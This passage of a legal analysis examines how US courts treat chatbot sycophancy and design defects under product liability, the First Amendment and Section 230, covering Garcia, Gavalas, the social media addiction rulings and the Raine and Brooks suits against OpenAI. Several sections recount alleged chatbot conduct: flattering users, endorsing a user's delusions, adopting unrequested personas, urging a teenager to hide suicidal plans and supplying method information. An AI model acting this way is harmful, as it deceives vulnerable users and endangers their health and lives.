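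Conway also had to decide whether the company owed Sewell a duty of care, which the negligence claim required. In Florida, people normally have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son, but Conway found a duty under another Florida rule, which requires people whose activities create a general and foreseeable risk to take care to reduce it if they can control it. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, and she held that they had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public. A plaintiff who loses on the product question could still use this part of the ruling.

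### Google as the maker of a component

Many companies build chatbots on models that other companies trained, so it matters whether the supplier of the model is liable too. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the injury. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective.

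Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, and that without Google's specialised computing hardware the app "wouldn't be a product". Showing only that the app used technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough. She alleged that the defect was the human-like nature of the integrated model. Conway let the claim proceed, contrasting it with an earlier case in which designing car seats with the carmaker did not make a company a substantial participant in putting them into the car. Conway also allowed a separate claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies, and she cited the warnings from Google's own staff.

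Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this reasoning could make anyone who supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other companies build with it. He thinks suppliers would respond by no longer offering their models to other companies. The car-seat comparison partly answers his concern, because a supplier that only rents out a standard model has not substantially participated in designing the app. But the first rule still applies to a supplier whose component is itself defective. If a model has a strong sycophantic tendency when it leaves the company that trained it, a plaintiff can sue that company even if it had little to do with the app.

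Conway's ruling never reached a higher court. The defendants asked to appeal early, and the court refused in July 2025, as Rinkerman records. The January 2026 settlement then ruled out an appeal after trial. The parties to *Montoya*, a similar Character.AI case, told their court that month that they had reached an agreement in principle. Other judges may find *Garcia* persuasive but don't have to follow it.

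### Which side sycophancy falls on

Of the allegations Conway sorted, the one about human mannerisms is closest to sycophancy. A character's "Uhm" is a word, yet she treated the habit of saying it as a design choice. The habit appears in conversations on every subject and expresses no opinion on any of them. In discussing Google's liability, she also accepted the language model's human-like nature as an alleged defect, so she evidently did not require a plaintiff to point to code that an engineer had written.

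Sycophancy can be described in the same way. A plaintiff could argue that the model's answers depend too heavily on what the user already believes, whatever the belief is. When a model affirms both sides of the same moral conflict, as models often did in the ELEPHANT benchmark, its answers hardly express a view about who was right. The plaintiff could therefore challenge the tendency without asking the court to condemn any particular idea.

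The comparison is limited because "Uhm" makes no claim about the world. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with a man that his coworkers are plotting against him, and the reply injures him because he believes it. To prove that the reply was sycophantic, he must show that he was wrong and that a better chatbot would have told him so. The jury would then be judging whether what the chatbot wrote was true, which seems much like judging its content.

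The answer probably depends on which behaviour the plaintiff complains about. Gushing praise is a manner of speaking, like the stutter. Endorsing a delusion is closer to the remarks about suicide that Conway classed as content. A plaintiff who complains of endorsement would do best to base the claim on the company's choice of reward signals and on measurements of how often the chatbot endorses delusions across many conversations. He would use his own transcript mainly to show how he was hurt. He would have an easier argument about a memory feature that increases agreement.

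### Whether the distinction holds up

Goldman calls the distinction between design and content "nonsensical". In his view, choosing how an app works is a form of expression, so the First Amendment should protect design choices too. He adds that no one can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does, which for a chatbot is producing text. He also argues that courts cannot call an app defective for lacking a feature that the government could not constitutionally require, such as age checks.

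In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages, so Goldman can no longer say that the Constitution rules out every duty to check ages. A law that required age checks for all chatbots might still fail, because chatbots are not pornographic websites.

His point about describing defects is harder to answer. The best reply is that a court can ask what the company would have to do to avoid liability, without dividing the app into a design part and a content part. If the company could meet its duty without suppressing any idea, the claim concerns design, even if the remedy changes some of the words users see. For example, a company could stop training on thumbs-up ratings, and its model could still discuss any subject and defend any position.

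This reply works better for sycophancy than Goldman allows, but not perfectly. The retrained model would contradict users more often, which changes what it tells them. Still, a duty to keep users' opinions from distorting the answers is neutral between those opinions, and courts generally accept neutral rules more readily than rules aimed at a particular message. A plaintiff who argued that the chatbot should never have discussed conspiracy theories would have a much harder case.

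### Google's argument about changing outputs

Google has made a different objection in *Gavalas v. Google*. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, brought the case in a federal court in California in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, the family alleges that Gavalas began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, in August 2025 and that its tone changed once he started using its voice feature. It allegedly adopted a persona he had not asked for, called him "husband" and "king", and spoke as if it were deflecting asteroids from the Earth. By late September, he was allegedly carrying out missions to "liberate" it. He later killed himself.

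Google responded in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that it was AI. The company wrote that it designs Gemini not to suggest self-harm and that its models generally handle such conversations well but "are not perfect".

On 15 May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), it argued, among other things, that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability. Searches up to December 2026 found no ruling on the motion.

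Strict liability requires a defect that existed when the product left the seller's hands. An engineer can take a saw apart to look for one, but such a defect may be harder to find in a chatbot. Gemini writes a new reply each time, partly in response to what the user has typed, and nobody at Google sees the reply before it appears. A persona that emerges over weeks of conversation may depend heavily on what the user wrote.

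The output changes, but the weights of a given version stay the same, and so does its disposition, which testers can measure before release. Automatic brakes also respond differently to every road, yet they can still be defective. To answer Google's argument, the plaintiff does need to identify something stable. Evidence that the same version of Gemini adopted similar personas with other users, or in simulated conversations of similar length, would help him much more than one strange transcript.

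The argument also makes it harder for Google to rely on *Winter* and *James*. Those courts were protecting fixed works that reached every reader or viewer in the same form, whereas Google emphasises that Gemini's words depend on the individual user.

### The First Amendment defence

The First Amendment restrains the government, but defendants can also raise it in lawsuits brought by private people such as Gavalas's father. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court has treated an award of damages under state law as government action. A company may rely on its own right to speak or on its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes.

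The defendants in *Garcia* relied on their users' First Amendment rights. Conway allowed this, comparing them to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had let challenge a law on behalf of young men barred from buying beer. The defendants also had to persuade her that the chatbot's output was speech. They compared its characters to those in video games. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. Conway said the defendants had not explained how the two were alike, or "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

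Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that if people at a company decide to exclude a message and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. She doubted whether this was equally true of an algorithm that shows people "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like", or of a language model left to determine what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like these last two examples. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", and left the question open.

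Goldman finds this absurd, because speech is stringing words together. He also points out that Barrett's opinion was a nonbinding concurrence. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, likewise argues that a model's output is speech, not conduct. Barthold warns in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that the government would otherwise decide what an AI system may tell people.

They are probably right that a chatbot's output is speech. People learn facts and encounter ideas in its replies, and the right to receive ideas would mean little if it covered only sentences written by humans. But a finding that the output is speech would not end the case, because courts award damages for fraud, defamation and negligent medical advice, all of which consist of words.

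Two older California cases suggest when the First Amendment might bar liability for speech. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. The Supreme Court of California upheld a negligence verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne over the suicide of a young man who had been listening to his records. The court distinguished *Weirum* partly because the disc jockey had urged his listeners on in real time.

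A chatbot that responds to a suicidal user seems closer to the disc jockey than to the record, because it interacts with one person at the moment of danger and can react to what he has just written. The comparison is imperfect, since the station's staff planned the contest, while no one at a chatbot company plans a particular conversation. Still, it suggests that Google's point about dynamic outputs could hurt a company that also relies on the First Amendment.

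Barrett's example of an algorithm that shows people what they will like also fits preference training fairly well. If a model flatters users because a reward signal pushed it towards replies that people rate highly, it is hard to identify a message that anyone at the company wanted to convey. OpenAI would have particular trouble claiming one, since its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. A company that deliberately trained its model to defend a set of political or religious views would have a much better claim to be speaking through it. But users' right to receive information does not depend on the company's intent, so a defendant could still argue that adults are entitled to a flattering chatbot if they want one.

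Other courts have been more receptive to the speech defence than Conway was. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive. It reasoned that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful", and treated "addictive" as little more than another word for "engaging". A company could make the same argument about "sycophantic", since readers enjoy writers who agree with them. Goldman criticises Conway for not discussing *Angelilli*. By contrast, Judge Edward Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block California's restrictions on personalised social media feeds, which the platforms had challenged on free speech grounds.

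In another pending case, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Section 230 and the company's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The protection has limits, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

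Most internet companies have relied on Section 230 at some point, but it fits a chatbot poorly because the company's model, not the user, generates the reply. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the statute does not apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on other arguments.

A company's argument that its model only rearranges text that other people wrote would be unconvincing for a reply that appears nowhere in the training data and concerns one user's private life. The argument might be stronger where a user has designed a character and shared it with others, since that user wrote the character's name and description. Garcia alleged that even these characters depended mainly on Character.AI's own programming and training data.

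The defence can also argue that a sycophantic model that repeats a user's delusion is, in a sense, repeating information he provided. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The model adds its endorsement and any new details to the user's delusion, and the plaintiff claims that these additions harmed him. A court that followed *Roommates.com* should therefore reject the defence's argument in most cases.

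Companies have had more success with Section 230 in cases about material that users posted. YouTube and TikTok raised both Section 230 and the First Amendment against a suit by Joann Bogard and others, and won in the *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*.

Some courts have let defamation plaintiffs sue over a model's output as the company's own. A Delaware judge ruled in July 2026 that the activist Robby Starbuck could sue Google because its earlier chatbot, Bard, had allegedly accused him of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she applied ordinary defamation law and left the novel questions about AI for later. A regional court in Munich went further and held that the AI summaries above Google's search results are Google's own content, as Techdirt reported the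 same month. The German court had to decide whose words the summaries were, a question similar to the one Section 230 raises, though it was not applying that law.

Section 230 is also hard to combine with a First Amendment defence, because a company must argue under the statute that the words came from someone else, but must claim them as its own to assert its own right to speak. Goldman suspects that the *Garcia* defendants relied on their users' rights partly to avoid choosing between these positions, since a company that admits to publishing a chatbot's replies gives up a useful defence in the next defamation suit. He thinks they gave up some of their strongest First Amendment arguments by doing so.

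## What courts and juries decided in the social media cases

Social media companies have a much better Section 230 defence than chatbot companies, because the posts on their sites come from other people. Plaintiffs got past it by suing over the design of the apps instead of the posts, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded one of them $6 million. Chatbot plaintiffs now use a similar approach, although the social media cases don't support it on every point.

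### Lemmon v. Snap

In May 2017 three boys died when their car ran off the road, hit a tree and caught fire. They had been driving at up to 123 miles an hour, and shortly before the crash one of them opened Snapchat to record their speed, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit's Snap Decision Limits Section 230 Immunity*. Snapchat had a Speed Filter, which printed the user's speed over a photo or video. Many users suspected that the app would reward them for a picture taken at more than 100 miles an hour.

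The parents of two of the boys sued Snap for negligent design. A district court dismissed their case under Section 230, but a federal appeals court reversed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Judge Wardlaw explained that the parents were suing Snap as a product designer, not as the publisher of other people's posts. A manufacturer has a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without altering its users' posts.

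Even under this reasoning, the digital rights group EFF points out, the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing the boys other people's pictures of speeding, even if those pictures had encouraged them. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, Goldman (2021) thought the court had probably left Section 230 in place wherever an alleged design defect produces third-party content, which he expected to cover most lawsuits. He also expected the parents to lose in the end. The appeals court had ruled only on immunity, so it did not have to decide whether Snapchat was a product for strict liability purposes or whether the filter had caused the crash.

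### The federal ruling of November 2023

By late 2023, hundreds of young people and their families, many school districts and more than thirty state attorneys general had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat in federal court. They alleged that the companies had designed the apps to addict children, causing depression, eating disorders and self-harm. The cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in northern California.

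The companies argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred all of the claims, and the plaintiffs argued that neither barred any. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected both positions in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. For each feature, she asked whether the company could fix it without changing how it published other people's content.

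Claims about weak age checks passed this test because a company that knew a user was a child could tell the parents without moving or removing any post. Claims about filters that alter a user's face also passed, because a girl can be harmed by seeing an altered picture of herself even if she never posts it. Claims about endless feeds failed because ending a feed would mean publishing less.

Her ruling on recommendation algorithms is more relevant to sycophancy. The plaintiffs argued that these algorithms were not really choosing information for people. They said TikTok's algorithm relied heavily on how long a user watched each video, and that its purpose was to keep children watching. Gonzalez Rogers held that the purpose made no difference, because deciding which posts to show to whom is publishing. She reasoned that otherwise any website that made money by holding people's interest would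 lose its immunity.

She then asked whether each surviving feature was a product, and refused to answer for a platform as a whole. She rejected an argument that the apps were tangible because they make phones buzz, since the phone itself produces the buzz. For each feature, she looked for a physical counterpart. Parental controls resemble the child-proof cap on a medicine bottle, and tools for limiting screen time resemble a kitchen timer. Both features are "content-agnostic", meaning they work the same way whatever the user is looking at. Conway took a similar approach in *Garcia* eighteen months later when she separated design allegations from content allegations.

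Sorting features this way is hard, even for a careful judge. Gonzalez Rogers listed the claim about default limits on session length among those that Section 230 barred, but later in the same order she treated it as a surviving claim and compared the limits to timers. She also dismissed the product claims under Ohio law because Ohio's statute covers only tangible products. That restriction would be a serious problem for a chatbot plaintiff there.

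### Judge Kuhl's ruling in the California cases

A month earlier, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court had ruled on similar allegations in the coordinated California cases, *Social Media Cases* (2023). She dismissed all four product liability claims, including two that the plaintiffs had framed as negligence, but allowed a general negligence claim and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed what it knew.

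Kuhl gave three reasons for rejecting product liability, the first of which was historical. Courts created strict liability for mass-produced goods sold through shops, when a buyer often had no contract with the manufacturer and could not easily prove carelessness. But a social media company deals directly with its users. The plaintiffs also alleged that the company had planned the features that hurt them, so they did not need a doctrine that dispenses with fault.

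Second, Kuhl thought the usual tests for a design defect assume that a product is "a static thing" with a known function. Everyone expects a lawn mower to cut grass. On a social media site, a grandmother may want pictures of her grandchildren, a business may want customers, and a child may want videos of puppies. The site also adapts to each of them over time. She did not see how a jury could decide what an ordinary consumer expects of such a site, or weigh its benefits against its risks.

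Her third reason was that the plaintiffs were really complaining about a course of conduct that the companies carried out through algorithms. Negligence law examines conduct directly, whereas using product liability would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole".

All three reasons apply at least as well to a chatbot, which deals directly with the user, adapts to what the user types, and has an even wider range of uses. The best counterargument concerns the second reason. Kuhl distinguished the social media sites from a faulty navigation chart partly because every pilot who used the chart would encounter the same defect. A model's tendency to agree is somewhat like the error in the chart, since every user of a given version gets the same weights, even though their conversations differ. Kuhl's ruling also does not bind the San Francisco judge hearing the OpenAI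 cases, and it did not concern a chatbot.

For negligence, Kuhl started from a California statute that makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. California courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly calls for them. She relied on a recent case in which a woman had tripped over a badly parked rental electric scooter. The rental company owed the woman a duty of care, partly because its app allowed it to find such scooters. Kuhl held that social media companies likewise had a duty not to harm users by how they designed and ran their platforms. The complaint alleged that heavy use by children was both foreseeable and intended, and that the companies' own research had identified the risks.

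A sycophancy plaintiff would have more trouble proving intention, because OpenAI published rules instructing its models not to flatter. But the plaintiff may not need to prove intention. The duty depends mainly on foreseeability, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its staff discussed the risk of sycophancy before the April 2025 update.

Kuhl also read Section 230 more narrowly than Gonzalez Rogers did. Kuhl reasoned that endless scrolling could addict a child whatever the posts contained, so a claim about that feature did not treat the company as the publisher of the posts. She compared the design features to the paper and binding of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, and the posts to the sonnets.

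| Issue | Gonzalez Rogers (federal) | Kuhl (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Possible for individual features, such as parental controls | Rejected |
| Negligence | Possible for the surviving features | Allowed |
| Weak age checks and parental controls | Not barred | Not barred |
| Appearance filters | Not barred | Not barred |
| Endless feed | Barred by Section 230 | Not barred |
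| Timing of notifications | Barred by Section 230 or the First Amendment | Not barred |
| Choosing which posts to show | Barred by Section 230 | Not part of the claim she allowed |

Part of the difference is procedural. In California a judge cannot use a demurrer to strike part of a claim, so Kuhl had to let the whole negligence claim through once she found one good theory in it. Gonzalez Rogers could remove allegations one by one. A chatbot plaintiff with both strong and weak allegations may therefore do better in California state court at this stage, although the defendant can still attack particular allegations with a separate motion to strike.

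### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first California bellwether trial concerned a young woman known in the court papers as K.G.M. and at trial as Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said she was on social media "all day long" as a child. She alleged that the apps had addicted her and worsened her anxiety, depression and distress about her appearance.

Meta, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, asked Judge Kuhl to end the case before trial. They argued that any harm to Kaley came from the content she watched. Kuhl refused in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). Kaley had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video by itself, contributed to her addiction. An expert witness was ready to testify that such features can cause this kind of harm. A jury had to decide whether the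 design or the content had injured her, because that was a question of fact.

By then, the remaining claims were negligence and negligent failure to warn. Meta argued that a warning would have made no difference because Kaley had not read Instagram's terms of service. Kuhl pointed out that the plaintiff's expert wanted large, prominent warnings, not more text in the terms. Kaley's mother had also testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers. She later learned of them from the television programme *60 Minutes*.

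Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the trial, which lasted almost eight weeks. The jury had to decide whether Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It did not have to find that social media was the main cause. The jurors also had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen, because of Section 230 (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*).

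This instruction was easier to follow for some features than for others. *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that the jury considered algorithmic recommendations as well as autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications. It is hard to see how a recommendation could hook anyone regardless of what it recommends. Kaley's own evidence was clearer, since she testified that cyberbullying on the apps made her feel bad but being away from them made her feel worse, so she kept scrolling.

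The companies' main defence was that her troubles had other causes. They pointed to evidence of abuse by her mother, her father's departure when she was three, and her fear that her sister would kill herself. They also argued that no one had diagnosed her with an addiction and that social media had come up only a little in her treatment. YouTube added that she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, the part of its site with infinite scroll.

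On 25 March 2026, the ninth day of deliberations, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that each one's negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. Jurors voted 10 to 2 on those questions and 9 to 3 on the damages. Nine of twelve votes is the minimum California requires in a civil case. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, which allowed it to add punitive damages. Neither Huamani and Ortutay nor the Daily Journal reports the jury's answer on the failure to warn.

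| | Meta | Google (YouTube) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

Meta's punitive damages were roughly 0.001 per cent of its shareholders' equity, which was about $217 billion. The verdict matters more for the thousands of similar cases still pending than for Meta's finances. Meta said that it disagreed with the verdict and that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

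The K.G.M. jury found that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube had been negligent. It did not find the platforms defective under strict liability, because Kuhl had dismissed those claims in 2023, although newspapers described the verdict as a win for a "product defect" theory. For chatbot plaintiffs, the case is good evidence that a jury will hold a technology company responsible for design choices that harm someone's mental health, but it did not settle whether a chatbot is a product.

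Plaintiffs in sycophancy cases may also be able to prove carelessness the way this plaintiff did. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents about the companies' goals, including YouTube's aim of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Two jurors said afterwards that the testimony of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "didn't sit well" with them because he seemed to change parts of it. In a sycophancy case, the comparable documents would show what a company rewarded its model for and what testers told the company.

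### New Mexico, the Meta settlement and the school districts

A New Mexico jury returned a far larger verdict against Meta, $375 million, in a case the state brought over harm to children. A state that sues under its consumer protection law can seek penalties for how a company treated the public, without proving that a particular design injured a particular child. The verdict is therefore a poor guide to what one injured chatbot user could recover. A later ruling dealt with the state's claim of public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares.

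In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement that requires it to change some of its designs. A settlement does not decide any legal question, so a court could not cite this one to show that the old designs were defective. But damages alone do not guarantee design changes, because a company that loses a case like Kaley's can pay the $4.2 million and leave the feed as it is.

School districts have had a harder time than individual users. They want the companies to cover the cost of dealing with students' problems, and those losses are less directly connected to an app's design than a student's own illness is. A California appeals court ruled against the districts in November 2026. The federal court had been more receptive. In a separate *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, it dismissed only part of the complaint by school districts and local governments.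 An employer or hospital trying to recover its costs from a chatbot company would face the same difficulty, but a user or bereaved parent would not.

### How far the reasoning extends to chatbots

Infinite scroll works the same way whatever is in the feed. If Instagram replaced every video with a different one, the feed would still have no end, and a jury could still ask whether the endless feed had harmed a child. The court could therefore tell Kaley's jury to ignore the videos.

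A judge could not sensibly give that instruction in a sycophancy trial, because whether a reply agrees with the user depends on what the reply means. The jurors would have to read the conversation and, if the user had a delusion, decide that he was wrong. Sycophancy is therefore not "content-agnostic" in the way a timer or a parental lock is, even though it may be neutral between opinions.

Section 230 meant the jurors in K.G.M. had to ignore the videos, but it is unlikely to cover replies that a chatbot company's own model wrote. Wardlaw noted in *Lemmon* that companies "remain on the hook when they create or develop their own internet content". Someone suing a chatbot company could therefore revive some arguments that failed before Gonzalez Rogers. She rejected the complaint about algorithms that hold people's attention because those algorithms were selecting users' posts. A company that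 trains its model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up is also giving people what they like, but it produces the replies itself.

The federal ruling helps the defence on the First Amendment. Gonzalez Rogers considered notifications that Snap wrote itself, such as those telling users they had won a trophy. The plaintiffs said Snap timed them to increase addictive use. Section 230 did not protect these messages because they were Snap's own, but she held that the First Amendment did. She could think of no fix that would not change when and how much Snap spoke. A chatbot company can argue that its case is stronger, because a sycophancy plaintiff wants to change what the chatbot says and not just when it says it.

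A plaintiff could answer that Gonzalez Rogers decided the point in a single paragraph, before Barrett expressed her doubts in *Moody* about algorithms that give people what they like. That answer may not be enough. Kuhl considered *Moody* in January 2025 and still found that the First Amendment did not protect endless scrolling, but she reasoned that it affects people "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed", which a sycophancy plaintiff cannot say of a chatbot's agreement.

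The product question also becomes harder when the claim is about words. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a statistical model that New Jersey courts used to decide whom to release before trial. A man released with the model's help had killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the model was not a product, partly because "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" are not products. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished the case because social media apps are distributed commercially and the claims about recommendations were no longer before her. Chatbots are also distributed commercially, but much of what they provide is guidance.

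A plaintiff could bring a chatbot case closer to Kaley's by complaining of a different injury. Suppose a chatbot's constant agreement kept a teenager talking until four in the morning for months, and she stopped sleeping and became depressed. Agreement would then have prolonged her use of the product, as autoplay does. The jury would have to find that the chatbot kept agreeing with her, but it would not have to decide whether she was right about anything. Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic replies made people more inclined to return for advice gives such a claim only a little support, because they measured intentions, not compulsive use. The argument would be of little help to the family of a man who used a chatbot for a week and died acting on a delusion it had endorsed.

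Some chatbot features fit the social media rulings without this difficulty, such as weak age checks, missing parental controls and the lack of a tool for users to limit their own time. A plaintiff would be wise to include them if they contributed to her injury. But if the jury found for her on those features alone, she would recover damages without establishing that sycophancy is a defect.

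## How the ChatGPT lawsuits plead sycophancy as a defect

The people suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT flatters and validates its users, but they also blame its memory, its human manner and its failure to end dangerous conversations. Sycophancy becomes more prominent with each of three complaints dating from October 2025 to June 2026. The complaints' accounts of the conversations and of what OpenAI knew are allegations.

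### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He killed himself on 11 April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025, they allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and gave him information about methods of suicide.

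The Raines blame several features of the model, GPT-4o, for this. Its memory, which OpenAI switched on by default, stored details of Adam's beliefs and feelings and used them to tailor replies. Phrases such as "I'm here for you" imitated human empathy, and many replies ended with an invitation to keep talking. ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book, but it never ended a conversation with Adam about suicide. Only one paragraph of the complaint deals mainly with sycophancy, alleging that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to flatter and validate users "even in moments of crisis" to win their trust and keep them talking.

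The lawsuits' main theory concerns OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. From 2022, the company's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, which told the model to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

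This theory avoids the objection that nobody designed the model's weights, because employees wrote these rules and changed them on known dates. But the change may be smaller than the Raines suggest. The 2022 guidelines, as they quote them, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than a ban on any discussion of suicide. The later versions also included an instruction to offer crisis resources.

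The Raines also write as if changing the Model Spec reprogrammed ChatGPT, but the Spec affects a model only as far as training makes the model follow it. The Spec discouraged sycophancy, for example, and OpenAI still released a sycophantic model. The Raines could answer that they win either way, because GPT-4o either followed dangerous rules or ignored safe ones. The text of the Spec might be enough to support the first argument, but the second depends on tests of how the model behaved.

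### The seven counts

| Count | What the Raines must show | What they allege |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design | GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | It became a child's confidant and then helped him plan his suicide |
| Strict liability, warning | OpenAI knew of the danger, or could have known from the science of the time | It gave no adequate warning about dependency or the limits of its safeguards |
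| Negligence, design | A reasonable company would have designed GPT-4o differently | OpenAI rushed its testing and gave the model conflicting rules |
| Negligence, warning | A reasonable company would have warned users and parents | Adam's parents had no reason to suspect the danger |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | It marketed GPT-4o as safe and practised psychotherapy without a licence |
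| Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongful acts caused Adam's death | His parents lost his company and support |
| Survival | Adam could have sued if he had lived | He suffered before he died |

The first count alleges a defective design under both tests that California accepts. Under the consumer expectations test, the Raines allege that nobody expects a chatbot to befriend a child and then coach him in suicide, or its safeguards to weaken in normal use. Under the risk-utility test, they allege that the danger far outweighed any benefit and that OpenAI had safer designs available.

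The plaintiffs' argument about consumer expectations is strong when a chatbot gives suicide instructions but would be weaker when it only flatters. People who have used chatbots for a while may well expect them to be too complimentary. Judge Kuhl also presents a difficulty, because she doubted that jurors could say what ordinary people expect of a social media site with so many uses.

The Raines then list the defects: conflicting directives, the lack of an automatic way to end conversations about suicide, and "engagement-maximizing features" that fostered dependency. They do not name sycophancy, although it could count as one of the engagement features. A jury could therefore find GPT-4o defective because it kept talking to a suicidal boy, without deciding whether it agreed with him too much.

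### What the Raines say OpenAI knew

Strict liability for a design defect doesn't depend on what the company knew. Knowledge matters more for the warning and negligence counts, and for punitive damages, which the Raines seek by alleging that OpenAI consciously disregarded children's safety.

They allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. They also allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to beat Google by a day, which cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time. They are vaguer about sycophancy. They write that researchers, journalists and mental health professionals had warned OpenAI that the model was too agreeable, but do not say who gave these warnings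 or when.

The Raines' best figures come from a safety test report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. They say GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on a test about self-harm instructions when testers sent single messages, but 73.5 per cent when they held longer conversations. A rate across many conversations is the right type of evidence for a disposition, but this test measured whether the model handled dangerous requests safely, not whether it agreed with users. OpenAI published the result four months after Adam died, so it is better evidence of what proper testing would have found than of what the company knew.

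The dates cause a similar problem for the sycophancy allegation. The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update it began releasing on 24 April 2025, thirteen days after Adam's death. OpenAI later acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while", which would help the Raines more.

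### Brooks v. OpenAI

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, says he had no history of mental illness. In his *Amended Complaint* of November 2025, he alleges that he asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain pi and ended up believing that he had founded a new branch of mathematics. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and told him it could break the encryption that protects global payments. He warned the National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

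Brooks spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and asked it for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy". He began to recover after describing his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which said the chance that they were real was close to zero.

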